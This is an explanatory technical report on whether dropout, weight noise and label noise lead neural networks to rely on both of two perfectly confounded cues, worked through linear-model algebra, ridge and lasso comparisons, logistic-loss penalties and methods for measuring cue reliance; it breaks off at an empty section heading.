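# Do dropout and training noise make a neural network use both of two correlated cues?

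## Two cues that always agree, and the kinds of noise used in training

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives examples with their correct answers, called labels. A loss function measures the network's error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label in those examples. Real data usually contain several cues, and some are confounded, meaning they occur together so regularly that no example, or almost none, separates them. Engineers also deliberately add randomness to training. The best-known method is dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. This report examines whether such randomness changes which of two confounded cues a network uses, or makes it use both.

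In the example used throughout this section, every training image shows either a red triangle or a blue square, and the network must learn to tell the two classes apart. Either colour or shape alone is enough to classify every image correctly. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built image sets of this kind and called them diagonal, because in a grid with colours along one side and shapes along the other, the training images fill only the diagonal. Blue triangles and red squares, which lie off the diagonal, never appear in training. The Gradient's 2020 essay *Shortcuts* has a similar example with stars and moons, in which an object's position in the picture and its shape predict its class equally well. Such a training set gives no reason to expect the network to learn one solution rather than the other.

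Let y be +1 for red triangles and −1 for blue squares. Suppose the model receives colour as a number x₁ = s₁y and shape as a number x₂ = s₂y, where the scales s₁ and s₂ are the numerical sizes of the two cues in the input. A linear model outputs the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)y. Colour contributes c₁ = w₁s₁ and shape contributes c₂ = w₂s₂, so the output matches the correct answer on every training image whenever c₁ + c₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs (c₁, c₂) meet this condition, including (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), and all of them give a loss of exactly zero. A model commits if it relies on one cue and ignores the other, as at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and hedges if it relies on both, as at (0.5, 0.5) or (0.6, 0.4).

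A cue's contribution is its weight multiplied by its scale, so comparing weights alone can be misleading. If colour has a scale of 4 and shape a scale of 1, then weights of 0.125 and 0.5 make the two cues contribute equally. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat scale as one part of availability, which is how easily a model can extract a cue. They distinguish this from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. Perfectly confounded cues are equally predictive by construction, so any preference between them must come from something else, such as their scale, the amount of computation needed to extract them, the starting weights, or the noise.

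The tie also holds for nonlinear models. Scimeca and colleagues prove that the weight settings that sort every cell of the grid by colour and those that sort every cell by shape both fit the diagonal images perfectly, and that the two sets do not overlap.

### Where each noise enters

Each training step follows the same order. The input features pass through weights into hidden units, which lie between input and output, and then through more weights to the output. The loss compares the output with the label. The procedure then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The kinds of noise studied here enter at different points in this sequence.

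Input dropout sets each input feature to zero with probability q, the drop rate, using a new random draw for every example. Hidden-unit dropout does the same to the outputs of hidden units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, call the result a "thinned" network, because the forward computation and the gradient for that example run only through the units that survived. After training, all units stay on, and the weights are scaled down to compensate for the extra activity. An equivalent convention divides the surviving values by 1 − q during training and leaves the final weights unchanged. Each value is then multiplied by a random number that is 0 with probability q and 1/(1 − q) otherwise, which has mean 1 and variance q/(1 − q). This variance, λ, sets the strength of dropout's penalty on the model under squared error, as derived in the next section. A drop rate of 0.5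 gives λ = 1, and 0.2 gives λ = 0.25.

Dropping an input feature removes a cue only if the cue is in that feature alone, as it is in the linear model above. In a picture of a red triangle, every pixel of the triangle is red. Blanking a random fifth of the picture's pixels leaves both the colour and the outline easy to see.

Additive weight noise adds a random number of fixed typical size to each weight. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) studies the version that matters here, which computes the gradient at the disturbed weights but applies the update to the undisturbed ones. Multiplicative weight noise scales each weight by a random factor around 1, so large weights get large disturbances and a weight of zero gets none. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen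 and colleagues, 2024) draws the factors from a bell curve centred on 1 and points out that this noise can imitate a disturbance of the input, since a neuron receives only the product of weight and input. For the same reason, zeroing a feature and zeroing its only weight have the same effect in the two-cue linear model. The equivalence fails in a wider network, where dropping one unit zeroes all of its outgoing connections together.

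Label noise enters at the loss and leaves the forward computation unchanged. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) analyses a procedure that adds fresh random noise to the labels at each step before computing the gradient. The red triangle's target might be 1.1 at one step and 0.9 at another. Because the noise averages to zero, the network learns nothing false from it in the long run, whereas a large network can memorise a fixed set of wrong labels. The noise does keep the weights jittering, mostly in the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

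### What the original argument for dropout was about

The rationale for dropout seems at first to answer the question of two cues. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) proposed dropout to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The paper attributed overfitting to co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit may become useful only in combination with several particular other units, because they correct each other's mistakes. A combination tuned so closely to the training set tends to fail on new data. Dropout omits each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time a training example is presented, so that "a hidden unit cannot rely on other hidden units being present". Each unit then has to be useful across a huge variety of random contexts. Srivastava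 and colleagues later compared this to conspiracies, saying that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to do their parts correctly.

This argument gives a reason why a unit should not depend on particular other units, but it does not cover what the units detect. A network whose units all detected colour, each useful independently of the others, would satisfy it completely. The 2012 paper comes closest to discussing input cues near its end, where it describes naive Bayes as an extreme case of dropout. Naive Bayes trains each input feature separately to predict the class and then multiplies the predictions together, so with the coloured shapes it would use both colour and shape. But this remark is about the extreme case, and Hinton and colleagues do not claim that ordinary dropout spreads reliance over confounded cues.

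A network can have redundant hidden units and still use only one cue. For example, suppose colour and shape have the same scale, 1, and the output is the average of ten hidden units that each copy the colour number. Switching off any five units and doubling the rest leaves the output unchanged, because all ten carry the same information. The network is robust to losing any of its units, but its contributions from colour and shape are (1, 0), so changing the triangle to a square doesn't affect the output.

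If five of the ten units copy shape instead, the contributions become (0.5, 0.5), and the network hedges. But the colour number and the shape number are always equal on the training images, so every hidden unit has exactly the same activity as its counterpart in the first network, and recording the units on training data can't distinguish the two networks. Hedging also doesn't require redundancy, since a single hidden unit can use both cues by averaging colour and shape.

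Srivastava and colleagues write that a network might protect itself against dropout by duplicating each hidden unit, but that this is a poor solution for the same reason that plain repetition is a poor code for a noisy channel. They expect units in a layer to keep learning different things. Even if they are right, the network might not use both cues, because its units could learn different things about colour alone, such as the redness of the centre, the lack of blue, and the contrast with the background.

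### Three ways to measure reliance

No single weight in a deep network measures how much a cue contributes to the output, so researchers change the input and observe how the output changes. Networks that use both cues and networks that rely on one give the same answers on ordinary test images, where the cues always agree. Each of the three usual methods therefore has to break the correlation between the cues.

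The conflict test uses inputs whose cues point to different answers, here a red square or a blue triangle. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made this test well known with photographs that combined the shape of one class with the surface texture of another. Removal takes away one cue and leaves the other, such as a grey triangle or a red blob with no clear outline. Shuffling gives each image the colour of another image picked at random but keeps its shape and label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define randomised accuracy as a network's accuracy on data shuffled in this way. If shuffling colour lowers accuracy on two classes to 50%, and shuffling shape changes neither the accuracy nor the distribution of the network's raw outputs, the network relies on colour alone.

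The linear model shows what the three tests measure. In the table, a positive output assigns the input to the class of red triangles, and a coin flip decides the class when the output is zero. The removal columns are for a red triangle.

| Contributions (colour, shape) | Output on a red square | Output, colour removed | Output, shape removed | Accuracy, colour shuffled | Accuracy, shape shuffled |
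|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% | 100% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |

The model in the middle row draws 40% of its output from shape, but it gives the same class on a red square as a model that ignores shape, and its two shuffled accuracies are also the same. Only the size of the output distinguishes the two models, which is why the condition on raw outputs in the test by Shah and colleagues matters. Removing a cue and measuring accuracy errs in the other direction. Both hedging models still classify the triangle correctly after losing either cue, so someone who looked only at the drop in accuracy would conclude that they relied on neither.

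Each method also has its own problems. Conflict tests often report the share of decisions that follow one cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that this gives a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also find that the standard shape-and-texture images don't cleanly separate the two cues, and that one cue can be easier to recognise than the other, so a network may follow the stronger cue whichever one it usually relies on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that a network can rely heavily on a cue in ordinary images even if it follows the other cue when the two conflict, so they prefer tests that remove cues.

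Removing a cue, though, can lower accuracy for reasons other than the network's reliance on it. If accuracy falls further when shape is scrambled than when texture is blurred, or the reverse, one operation may simply have destroyed more of the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated how much harder each operation made the classes to tell apart, and compared the two at equal damage. Burgert's team had found that standard image networks rely more on shape than on texture, but the matched comparison found that they rely more on texture. The later study also scrambled shape by a different operation, so the matching may not explain the whole reversal, but an unmatched comparison still deserves little trust. Input dropout adds another complication because it trains a network on inputs with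 missing features. The network may cope better with removal partly for that reason, however much it relies on each cue.

Shuffling a cue can force a model to make predictions about cases that do not occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of pregnant men, who appear when pregnancy status is shuffled in a model that also includes gender. When cues are perfectly confounded, only these unseen combinations are informative. In the example of red triangles and blue squares, half of the shuffled images are red squares or blue triangles, so shuffling is a conflict test in which only half the images contain a conflict. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricted shuffles that keep to plausible combinations. This works when cues are loosely related, but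 *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that shuffling within narrow groups can badly underrate a cue that is highly correlated with another. In the extreme case of perfect confounding, shuffling colour only among the triangles leaves every triangle red, so the measured importance of colour is zero for any network, and the same is true of shape.

### Sharpness and gradient starvation

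Among solutions that fit equally well, training can favour some over others because of their sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Sharpness is measured here as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Adding small independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss, on average, by about σ²/2 times that trace.

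Gradient starvation occurs when one cue already explains the training examples, leaving the network little signal to learn another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If the network learns colour first, it soon classifies every training image correctly and with confidence, and the gradient becomes too small to do much to strengthen the weights that respond to shape. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) give a precise definition for the usual classification loss, in which one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second.

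## What noise does to two cues in a linear model

The linear model of colour and shape can be solved exactly, so algebra shows which split between the two cues each kind of noise favours. The answer also depends on the loss function. Squared error is easier to analyse because the expected loss depends only on the mean and variance of the model's noisy output. The logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, leads to the same preference when the cues always agree, but large weights and disagreeing cues affect it quite differently.

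### Squared error without noise

The squared error on every training image is (1 − c₁ − c₂)², which is zero everywhere on the line c₁ + c₂ = 1. Where training ends on that line depends on where it starts. Each step of gradient descent changes w₁ by some multiple of s₁ and w₂ by the same multiple of s₂. The weights therefore move along a fixed line, and s₂w₁ − s₁w₂ keeps its starting value. If both scales are 1, this value is the difference between the two contributions, so a model that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), with the gap still 0.4.

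If the weights start at zero, the two cues' final contributions to the output are in the ratio s₁² to s₂². The scales are squared because a larger cue makes its weight grow faster, and each unit of that weight also adds more to the output. With scales of 2 and 1, the contributions are (0.8, 0.2). With scales of 10 and 1, colour supplies 99% of the output. So gradient descent without noise can use both cues in this model, but it may rely on one so heavily that the result is hard to distinguish from using that cue alone.

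### Input dropout

Input dropout multiplies each cue by its own random number, which has mean 1 and variance λ = q/(1 − q). The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Here the average is still c₁ + c₂, and because the two random numbers are independent, the variance is λc₁² + λc₂². The model therefore minimises

(1 − c₁ − c₂)² + λ(c₁² + c₂²).

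Srivastava and colleagues derive the same penalty for any number of features. Each feature adds λ times its squared weight times the sum of its squared values in the data. A cue twice as large needs half the weight to make the same contribution, so its penalty is the same. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe the result as a form of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) applied after rescaling every feature to the same size.

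Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives λc₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂ and λc₂ = 1 − c₁ − c₂. The right-hand sides are identical, so c₁ and c₂ are equal, and each is 1/(2 + λ). With any drop rate above zero, the objective curves upwards in every direction, so this is the only minimum. It does not depend on the scales.

At a drop rate of 0.5, λ is 1. In the best model that uses both cues, each cue contributes 1/3 and the expected loss is 1/3. In the best model that uses colour alone, colour contributes 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/2. Using both cues gives a lower loss because dropout is less likely to remove both than to remove any given one. It removes both in a quarter of draws, and the two-cue model then outputs zero, with a squared error of 1. In the other three quarters, that model outputs either 2/3 or 4/3, with a squared error of 1/9. The colour model is exactly right whenever colour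 survives, but it outputs zero in the other half of draws.

The total contribution of 2/3 is less than the target of 1, but this shrinkage does not change any classification because the output keeps its sign.

Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) give a formula for the minimum in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*. Apart from an overall rescaling, dropout gives the solution that ordinary least squares would give if the correlation between any two features were multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the drop rate. At a drop rate of 0.5, two perfectly correlated cues are treated as if their correlation were 0.5. Two cues with a correlation of 0.5 each carry some information that the other lacks, so least squares uses both. When the features are uncorrelated, dropout changes only the overall size of the least squares weights, so in a linear model with squared error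 it can change the balance between cues only through their correlation.

The equal split is between features, so the two cues contribute equally when each occupies one feature. Suppose instead that the input contains three copies of the colour number and one shape number. By the same calculation, each of n features contributes 1/(n + λ), so at a drop rate of 0.5 each of the four contributes 1/5. Colour then supplies three quarters of the output and shape one quarter. The model still uses both cues, but the choice of input format affects how much each contributes.

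### The other kinds of noise

Additive input noise adds a random number of variance σ² to each cue. This adds σ²(w₁² + w₂²) to the variance of the output, which is the same penalty as ordinary weight decay and falls on the weights themselves, not on the contributions. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the classical account of how input noise relates to such penalties in neural networks, where the equivalence holds for weak noise. In linear regression, it is exact for noise of any strength, as Wager and colleagues point out.

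A penalty on weights favours the cue with the larger scale, because a smaller weight on it makes the same contribution to the output. At the minimum, each weight is proportional to its cue's scale, so the contributions are in the ratio s₁² to s₂². With s₁ = 2 for colour and s₂ = 1 for shape, colour supplies 80% of the output and shape 20%. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same ratio without noise, so in that case additive input noise doesn't change the split. Dropout changes it from 80:20 to 50:50.

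Multiplicative weight noise behaves like dropout. If each weight is multiplied by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance τ², the output's variance is τ²(c₁² + c₂²), which is dropout's penalty with τ² in place of λ. Expected squared error depends only on the mean and variance, so the shape of the distribution makes no difference. Factors drawn from a bell curve with mean 1 and variance q/(1 − q) give the same objective as dropout's factors of 0 and 1/(1 − q). Srivastava and colleagues compared the two distributions in deep networks, applying both to the units and matching their means and variances. Bell-curve noise gave a slightly lower error rate than dropout on handwritten digits (0.95% against 1.08%) and nearly the same rate on small photographs (12.5% against 12.6%).

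Additive weight noise of variance σ² adds σ²(s₁² + s₂²) to the expected loss. This term does not depend on the weights, so it is the same however the model splits its weight between the two cues. This follows from the general formula of Orvieto and colleagues, in which the extra term under squared error grows with the squared sensitivity of the output to each weight. In a linear model, that sensitivity is the input feature, which training cannot change. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is 2(s₁² + s₂²) everywhere, so by this measure no solution is flatter than any other.

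Label noise adds only its own variance to the expected squared error. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) showed that weak noise on the outputs of a multilayer network also changes the objective only by a constant, and concluded that it cannot improve generalisation. That conclusion concerns the average objective. In networks with more than one layer, the random fluctuations that label noise causes during training can have additional effects.

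In the one-layer model, even the jitter cannot change the split between the two cues. Label noise changes the size of the error at each step, as does additive weight noise when the update is applied to the undisturbed weights. But the error still multiplies s₁ and s₂ by the same amount, so the weights jitter along a single direction and s₂w₁ − s₁w₂ keeps exactly its initial value.

The table collects these calculations.

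| Noise | Term added to the expected squared error | Colour : shape, scales 1 and 1 | Colour : shape, scales 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | depends on the start | depends on the start |
| Input dropout | λ(c₁² + c₂²) | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 |
| Multiplicative weight noise | τ²(c₁² + c₂²) | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 |
| Additive input noise | σ²(w₁² + w₂²) | 50 : 50 | 80 : 20 |
| Additive weight noise | σ²(s₁² + s₂²), a constant | depends on the start | depends on the start |
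| Label noise | its variance, a constant | depends on the start | depends on the start |

### Ridge regression and the lasso

Statisticians faced the problem of interchangeable predictors well before dropout existed. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Zou and Hastie (2005) compared the two on correlated predictors in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. One of their examples was the search for genes connected with a disease. A data set may have thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, and genes on the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. They wanted a method that would keep the whole group of correlated genes, but wrote that the lasso tends to select one member and "does not care which one is selected".

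Ridge and lasso penalties treat two identical predictors differently. Suppose the two weights must add up to 1. The ridge penalty is 1 if one predictor has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, while the lasso penalty is 1 for any split in which neither weight is negative. Zou and Hastie prove more generally that any strictly convex penalty gives identical predictors identical weights. A penalty is strictly convex if the average of two different weight settings always has a penalty below the average of their penalties. With the lasso, all splits of the same total are equally good as long as the weights don't have opposite signs.

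So the lasso does not break a perfect tie, and its reputation for keeping one predictor comes from cases where the predictors differ a little. A review of methods for predicting traits from genes, *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, describes the lasso as choosing arbitrarily among highly correlated predictors and breaking down when all of them are identical. In the example of colour and shape, unequal scales are enough of a difference for the lasso to keep only one cue. With scales of 2 and 1, one unit of contribution from colour adds half as much to the lasso penalty as one unit from shape, and a direct calculation puts the whole output on colour. The lasso would also use only colour with scales of 1.01 and 1, whereas ridge regression would then divide the output almost equally between the two cues.

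Ridge regression also tends to give similar weights to cues that agree on nearly every example. For standardised predictors with correlation r and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie show that the two weights differ by at most √(2(1 − r)) divided by the strength of the ridge penalty, in units of the total size of the targets. At a correlation of 0.98 the square root is 0.2, and at 0.995 it is 0.1. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak, so it guarantees nearly equal weights only if the penalty is strong enough or the correlation is close enough to 1. Their elastic net adds the lasso and ridge penalties together, and the ridge part keeps correlated predictors in the model as a group.

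Under squared error, dropout acts like ridge rather than the lasso, except that it penalizes contributions instead of raw weights. Noise can also act like the lasso once a model has more than one layer. Orvieto and colleagues show that additive weight noise amounts to a lasso penalty in a simple two-layer model.

### What happens during an actual training run

We can't tell from the location of a minimum how long training takes to reach it. When colour and shape both have scale 1, the drop rate is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the distance between the total contribution and its final value halves about every 16 steps on average, while the difference between the two contributions halves about every 310 steps. A model with light dropout therefore learns to classify the images long before it uses both cues equally, and if training stops early, much of the starting imbalance remains.

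The random draws also keep the weights moving. Clara and colleagues analysed gradient descent with a fresh dropout mask at every step, whereas most earlier work analysed the averaged objective instead. With a small enough fixed learning rate, the expected weights converge exponentially fast to the minimum of that objective. Individual runs don't settle there, because some randomness from the masks never dies out. The average of the weights over a run does converge. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) adds a central limit theorem for the weights around the penalised solution, and shows that their long-run distribution does not depend on where they started.

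For the two cues in the example above, with one image per step, an approximate calculation gives c₁ − c₂ a persistent fluctuation with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Each contribution averages 0.47, so the fluctuation is much too small to stop the model from using both cues, although the split would rarely be exactly even at any given step.

Clara and colleagues also examined a simplified variant that computes the error with every feature present and then skips a random selection of the weight updates. When the features are not perfectly correlated, this variant converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, with no dropout penalty. With two confounded cues, its updates stop as soon as c₁ + c₂ reaches 1, whatever the split between them. Skipping updates at random is therefore not enough to make the model share weight between the cues. Ordinary dropout does so because it computes the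 error while a cue is missing.

The ridge equivalence is much less reliable in deep networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, fitted a single ridge coefficient to networks trained with dropout, then retrained them from the same starting weights with that ridge penalty instead of dropout. The retrained networks did not match the originals' test performance. A single penalty on the squared weights may capture part of what dropout does in a deep network, but evidently not all of it.

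### Logistic loss and cues that agree

The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where the score z is the model's output multiplied by the correct label. At a score of zero, the model gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. At a score of 4, the loss is 0.018. For the red triangles and blue squares the score is c₁ + c₂, so without noise the loss again depends only on the total. The loss keeps falling as the total grows, so no finite total minimizes it.

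Wager and colleagues approximated the penalty that dropout adds to this loss. Their approximation multiplies each squared contribution by λ/2 instead of λ, and also by π(1 − π), where π is the model's predicted probability for the class. This factor is largest when π is 1/2 and close to zero when π is near 0 or 1. They call the penalty adaptive because it varies with the data and the model's predictions.

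As a result, features that are usually zero but informative when present can get large weights. In a simulation by Wager and colleagues, 50 useful features were each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 nuisance features were always active. With 75 training examples, a model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples containing a useful feature, against 66% for one trained with an L2 penalty, the logistic counterpart of ridge regression. Wager and colleagues add that, to get a large weight, a rare feature must also be "positively co-adapted with other features", so that the model makes confident predictions whenever the feature is active. This seems to conflict with the original account of dropout, which said that it prevents co-adaptation, but that account was about hidden units.

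Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, worked with the exact penalty, which is the average loss with dropout minus the loss without it. The table gives the average loss on a single image with features (1, 1), a drop rate of 0.5 and a total score of 4, for a model that uses only colour, with weights (4, 0), and for one that uses both features equally, with weights (2, 2). Dropout doubles the features it keeps, as usual.

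| Cues that survive | Probability | Score and loss, weights (4, 0) | Score and loss, weights (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 8, loss 0.0003 | 8, loss 0.0003 |
| Colour only | 1/4 | 8, loss 0.0003 | 4, loss 0.018 |
| Shape only | 1/4 | 0, loss 0.693 | 4, loss 0.018 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0, loss 0.693 | 0, loss 0.693 |
| Average loss | | 0.347 | 0.182 |

Both models have a loss of 0.018 without dropout, so the penalties are about 0.329 for the committed model and 0.164 for the hedging one. Nearly all of each penalty comes from the draws that remove every cue the model uses, which are half the draws for the committed model and a quarter for the hedging one. The approximation by Wager and colleagues gives penalties of 0.141 and 0.071, which are less than half the true values but in the same two-to-one ratio.

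The approximation fails badly for very confident models. If the committed model's weight rises from 4 to 10, the approximate penalty falls to about 0.002, whereas the exact one is 0.347. In their experiments, Wager and colleagues had found that the approximation got somewhat less accurate at high confidence, but by much less than this. Helmbold and Long prove that the exact penalty on a model that uses a single feature rises towards, but never exceeds, (1 − p) ln 2 as the weight grows, where p is the probability of keeping a feature. If the feature is zero in some examples, the limit is proportionally lower.

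An L2 penalty has no such ceiling. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2 and no penalty, so a penalty above ln 2 would effectively rule out a solution. The dropout penalty for one feature always stays below ln 2, so dropout never rules out relying on one cue, however large the weight. It only penalizes this more than relying on both. For k cues that always agree, the limiting penalty is (1 − p)^k ln 2. At a drop rate of 0.5, that is 0.347 for one cue, 0.173 for two and less than 0.001 for ten.

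Helmbold and Long's Proposition 12 shows how dropout begins to favour sharing weight between two features. It considers a single example in which both features are positive, a keep probability of 1/2, and a model with a positive weight on the second feature and none on the first. The dropout penalty falls as the first weight rises from zero, whereas ridge and lasso penalties can only rise when a weight moves away from zero. For a model with weights (4, 0) and features (1, 1), the calculated slope of the dropout penalty is −0.23 per unit of weight on shape, in addition to any improvement the extra weight brings to the ordinary loss.

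This also lets dropout counteract gradient starvation, at least in the linear model. Without dropout, the gradient on the shape weight is only 0.018 once the score from colour reaches 4. With a drop rate of 0.5 it is 0.25, about fourteen times as large, because colour is missing in half of the draws that keep shape, and the model's prediction in those draws is at chance. If the score from colour rises to 10, the gradient without dropout shrinks to about 0.00005, but with dropout it stays at 0.25 because the colour score has no effect on the draws where colour is missing.

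But once the weights are large, the preference for an even split is much weaker than under squared error. With a total score of 20, the average losses for weights of (10, 10) and (18, 2) differ by less than 0.005, while moving to (20, 0) adds about 0.17. A weight of 2 on shape already produces a score of 4 when colour is missing, so increasing it further barely lowers the loss. Training also doesn't settle at a best split. Helmbold and Long prove that the dropout objective has no unique minimum if any feature is perfect (never points to the wrong class), and here both cues are perfect. The weights can keep growing, with both cues in use and their ratio only loosely determined.

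### Logistic loss and cues that disagree

Under squared error, dropout's penalty is the same whether two cues point the same way or in opposite directions, because it contains only the squares of their contributions. Under logistic loss, the penalty depends on the signs of the contributions. Helmbold and Long show that if a model's two contributions have opposite signs on even one kind of example, this penalty grows without limit as the weights grow together.

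With weights of (4, 2) and a drop rate of 0.5, an image with features (1, 1) has contributions of 4 and 2 and a penalty of 0.18. An image with features (1, −1) has contributions of 4 and −2 and a penalty of 1.06, which is more than ln 2. Its score is positive when both cues are present, but if only the second survives, the doubled score is −4, and the model makes a confident mistake with a loss of about 4. Doubling both weights leaves the first penalty almost unchanged, at 0.17, and raises the second to 2.16. When the cues agree, either one alone still gives the correct answer, but when they disagree, dropping one removes the contribution that was offsetting the other.

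On some problems, a good model needs that restraint. Helmbold and Long construct one with two features and three kinds of example, all in the same class: (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal positive weights classify all three correctly, as does the solution found with sufficiently mild L2 regularisation. The dropout solution misclassifies at least a third of the examples at any drop rate of 1/3 or more. When dropout removes the first feature from either of the first two kinds, it leaves only a negative second feature with a positive label, which pushes the second weight below zero. But classifying all three kinds correctly requires that weight to be positive.

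Helmbold and Long's larger counterexample has n features, where n is even. One feature is right 90% of the time. Among the rest, the correct features outnumber the wrong ones by exactly one on every example, so their majority vote is always right, although each feature on its own is barely better than chance. Weak L2 regularisation, with a strength of at most 1/(30n), reaches perfect accuracy by giving the 90% feature less weight than any of the others. With a drop rate of 0.5 and n above 125, the dropout solution puts too much weight on the 90% feature and is wrong at least 10% of the time. Helmbold and Long prove the same error rate for four features and conjecture that dropout fails for every even n from four upwards.

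With 126 features, 63 of the 125 weaker ones are right on each example, so their majority vote is always right when none are dropped. If dropout removes each feature with probability 0.5 and a coin flip decides ties, the majority of the remaining weaker features is right only about 54% of the time, by a normal approximation. A guess based on the 90% feature alone, with a coin flip when it is dropped, is right 70% of the time. The 90% feature is therefore the better guide during training, even though the majority vote is better after training, when no features are dropped.

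The opposite failure occurs in another of Helmbold and Long's constructions, where the most accurate feature is numerically tiny and the others are larger but less reliable. Using the accurate feature properly requires a very large weight, which an L2 penalty discourages but dropout allows. Under the conditions of their theorems, dropout at a rate of 0.5 does as well as the accurate feature permits, while the L2 solution is wrong at least 30% of the time. A small but reliable cue can therefore dominate a model trained with dropout, even though the same noise makes the model spread weight across cues that are equally reliable and always agree.

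## Dropout on hidden units: many copies of one cue, or both cues?

Input dropout favours using both colour and shape because it sometimes deletes one cue and leaves the other. Dropout on hidden units leaves both cues intact in the image but deletes the outputs of some units, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. Whether it also favours using both cues depends largely on whether training can change what the units detect.

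### The penalty on hidden units

Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer, where each unit contributes its activity times its outgoing weight. Dropout multiplies each contribution by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance λ. By the same calculation as for input features, the expected squared error is the ordinary squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared contributions, averaged over the training examples. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, prove that this formula is exact for a network of any depth with a linear output, as long as dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. They also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was above 88% with either the random noise or the penalty, and 79% with neither. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) develops a penalty of this kind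 for transformers.

The penalty depends only on each unit's outputs on the training examples. When the two cues have the same scale, colour units and shape units have indistinguishable outputs on those examples, so the penalty applies to both in the same way.

Suppose a layer has 2n units, of which n copy colour and n copy shape, and training changes only the outgoing weights. For a given total output, the penalty is lowest when all the units in use contribute equally. If the network uses both groups, each unit contributes 1/(2n), and the penalty is 2n × λ/(2n)², or λ/(2n). If it uses only the colour units, each contributes 1/n, and the penalty is λ/n, so hidden-unit dropout favours using both cues here. With n = 1, the layer is the same as the two-cue linear model with input dropout.

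If training can also change the incoming weights, the shape units can turn into colour units, giving the network 2n copies of colour. Each copy contributes 1/(2n), so the penalty is again λ/(2n). This is the same as for using both cues, so the penalty no longer favours using both.

| Units in use | Penalty at a total output of 1 | Lowest expected loss with n = 5 and a drop rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
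| n copies of colour | λ/n | 0.167 |
| n copies of colour and n of shape | λ/(2n) | 0.091 |
| 2n copies of colour | λ/(2n) | 0.091 |

Dropout slightly shrinks the output, and the last column accounts for this. With k equal units in use, the lowest expected loss is λ/(k + λ), regardless of which cues the units take as input.

The tie does not depend on squared error or on which hidden layers have dropout. In any network that receives colour and shape as two numbers, all the first-layer weight on shape can be moved to colour, and rescaled if the two cues differ in size, without changing any hidden unit's activity on any training image. The output and the loss therefore stay the same too, whichever hidden units dropout removes.

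Even when the units are fixed, the preference for both cues is weak in a wide layer. At a drop rate of 0.5, using 1,000 units instead of 500 lowers the expected squared error by only about 0.001. Under logistic loss, the preference shrinks even faster as the layer widens, because almost all of a very confident model's loss comes from the rare draws that drop every unit it uses. The fixed units may also be split unevenly between the cues. If nine units read colour and one reads shape, dropout makes all ten contribute equally, so colour supplies 90% of the output.

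### Where training ends when the objective has no preference

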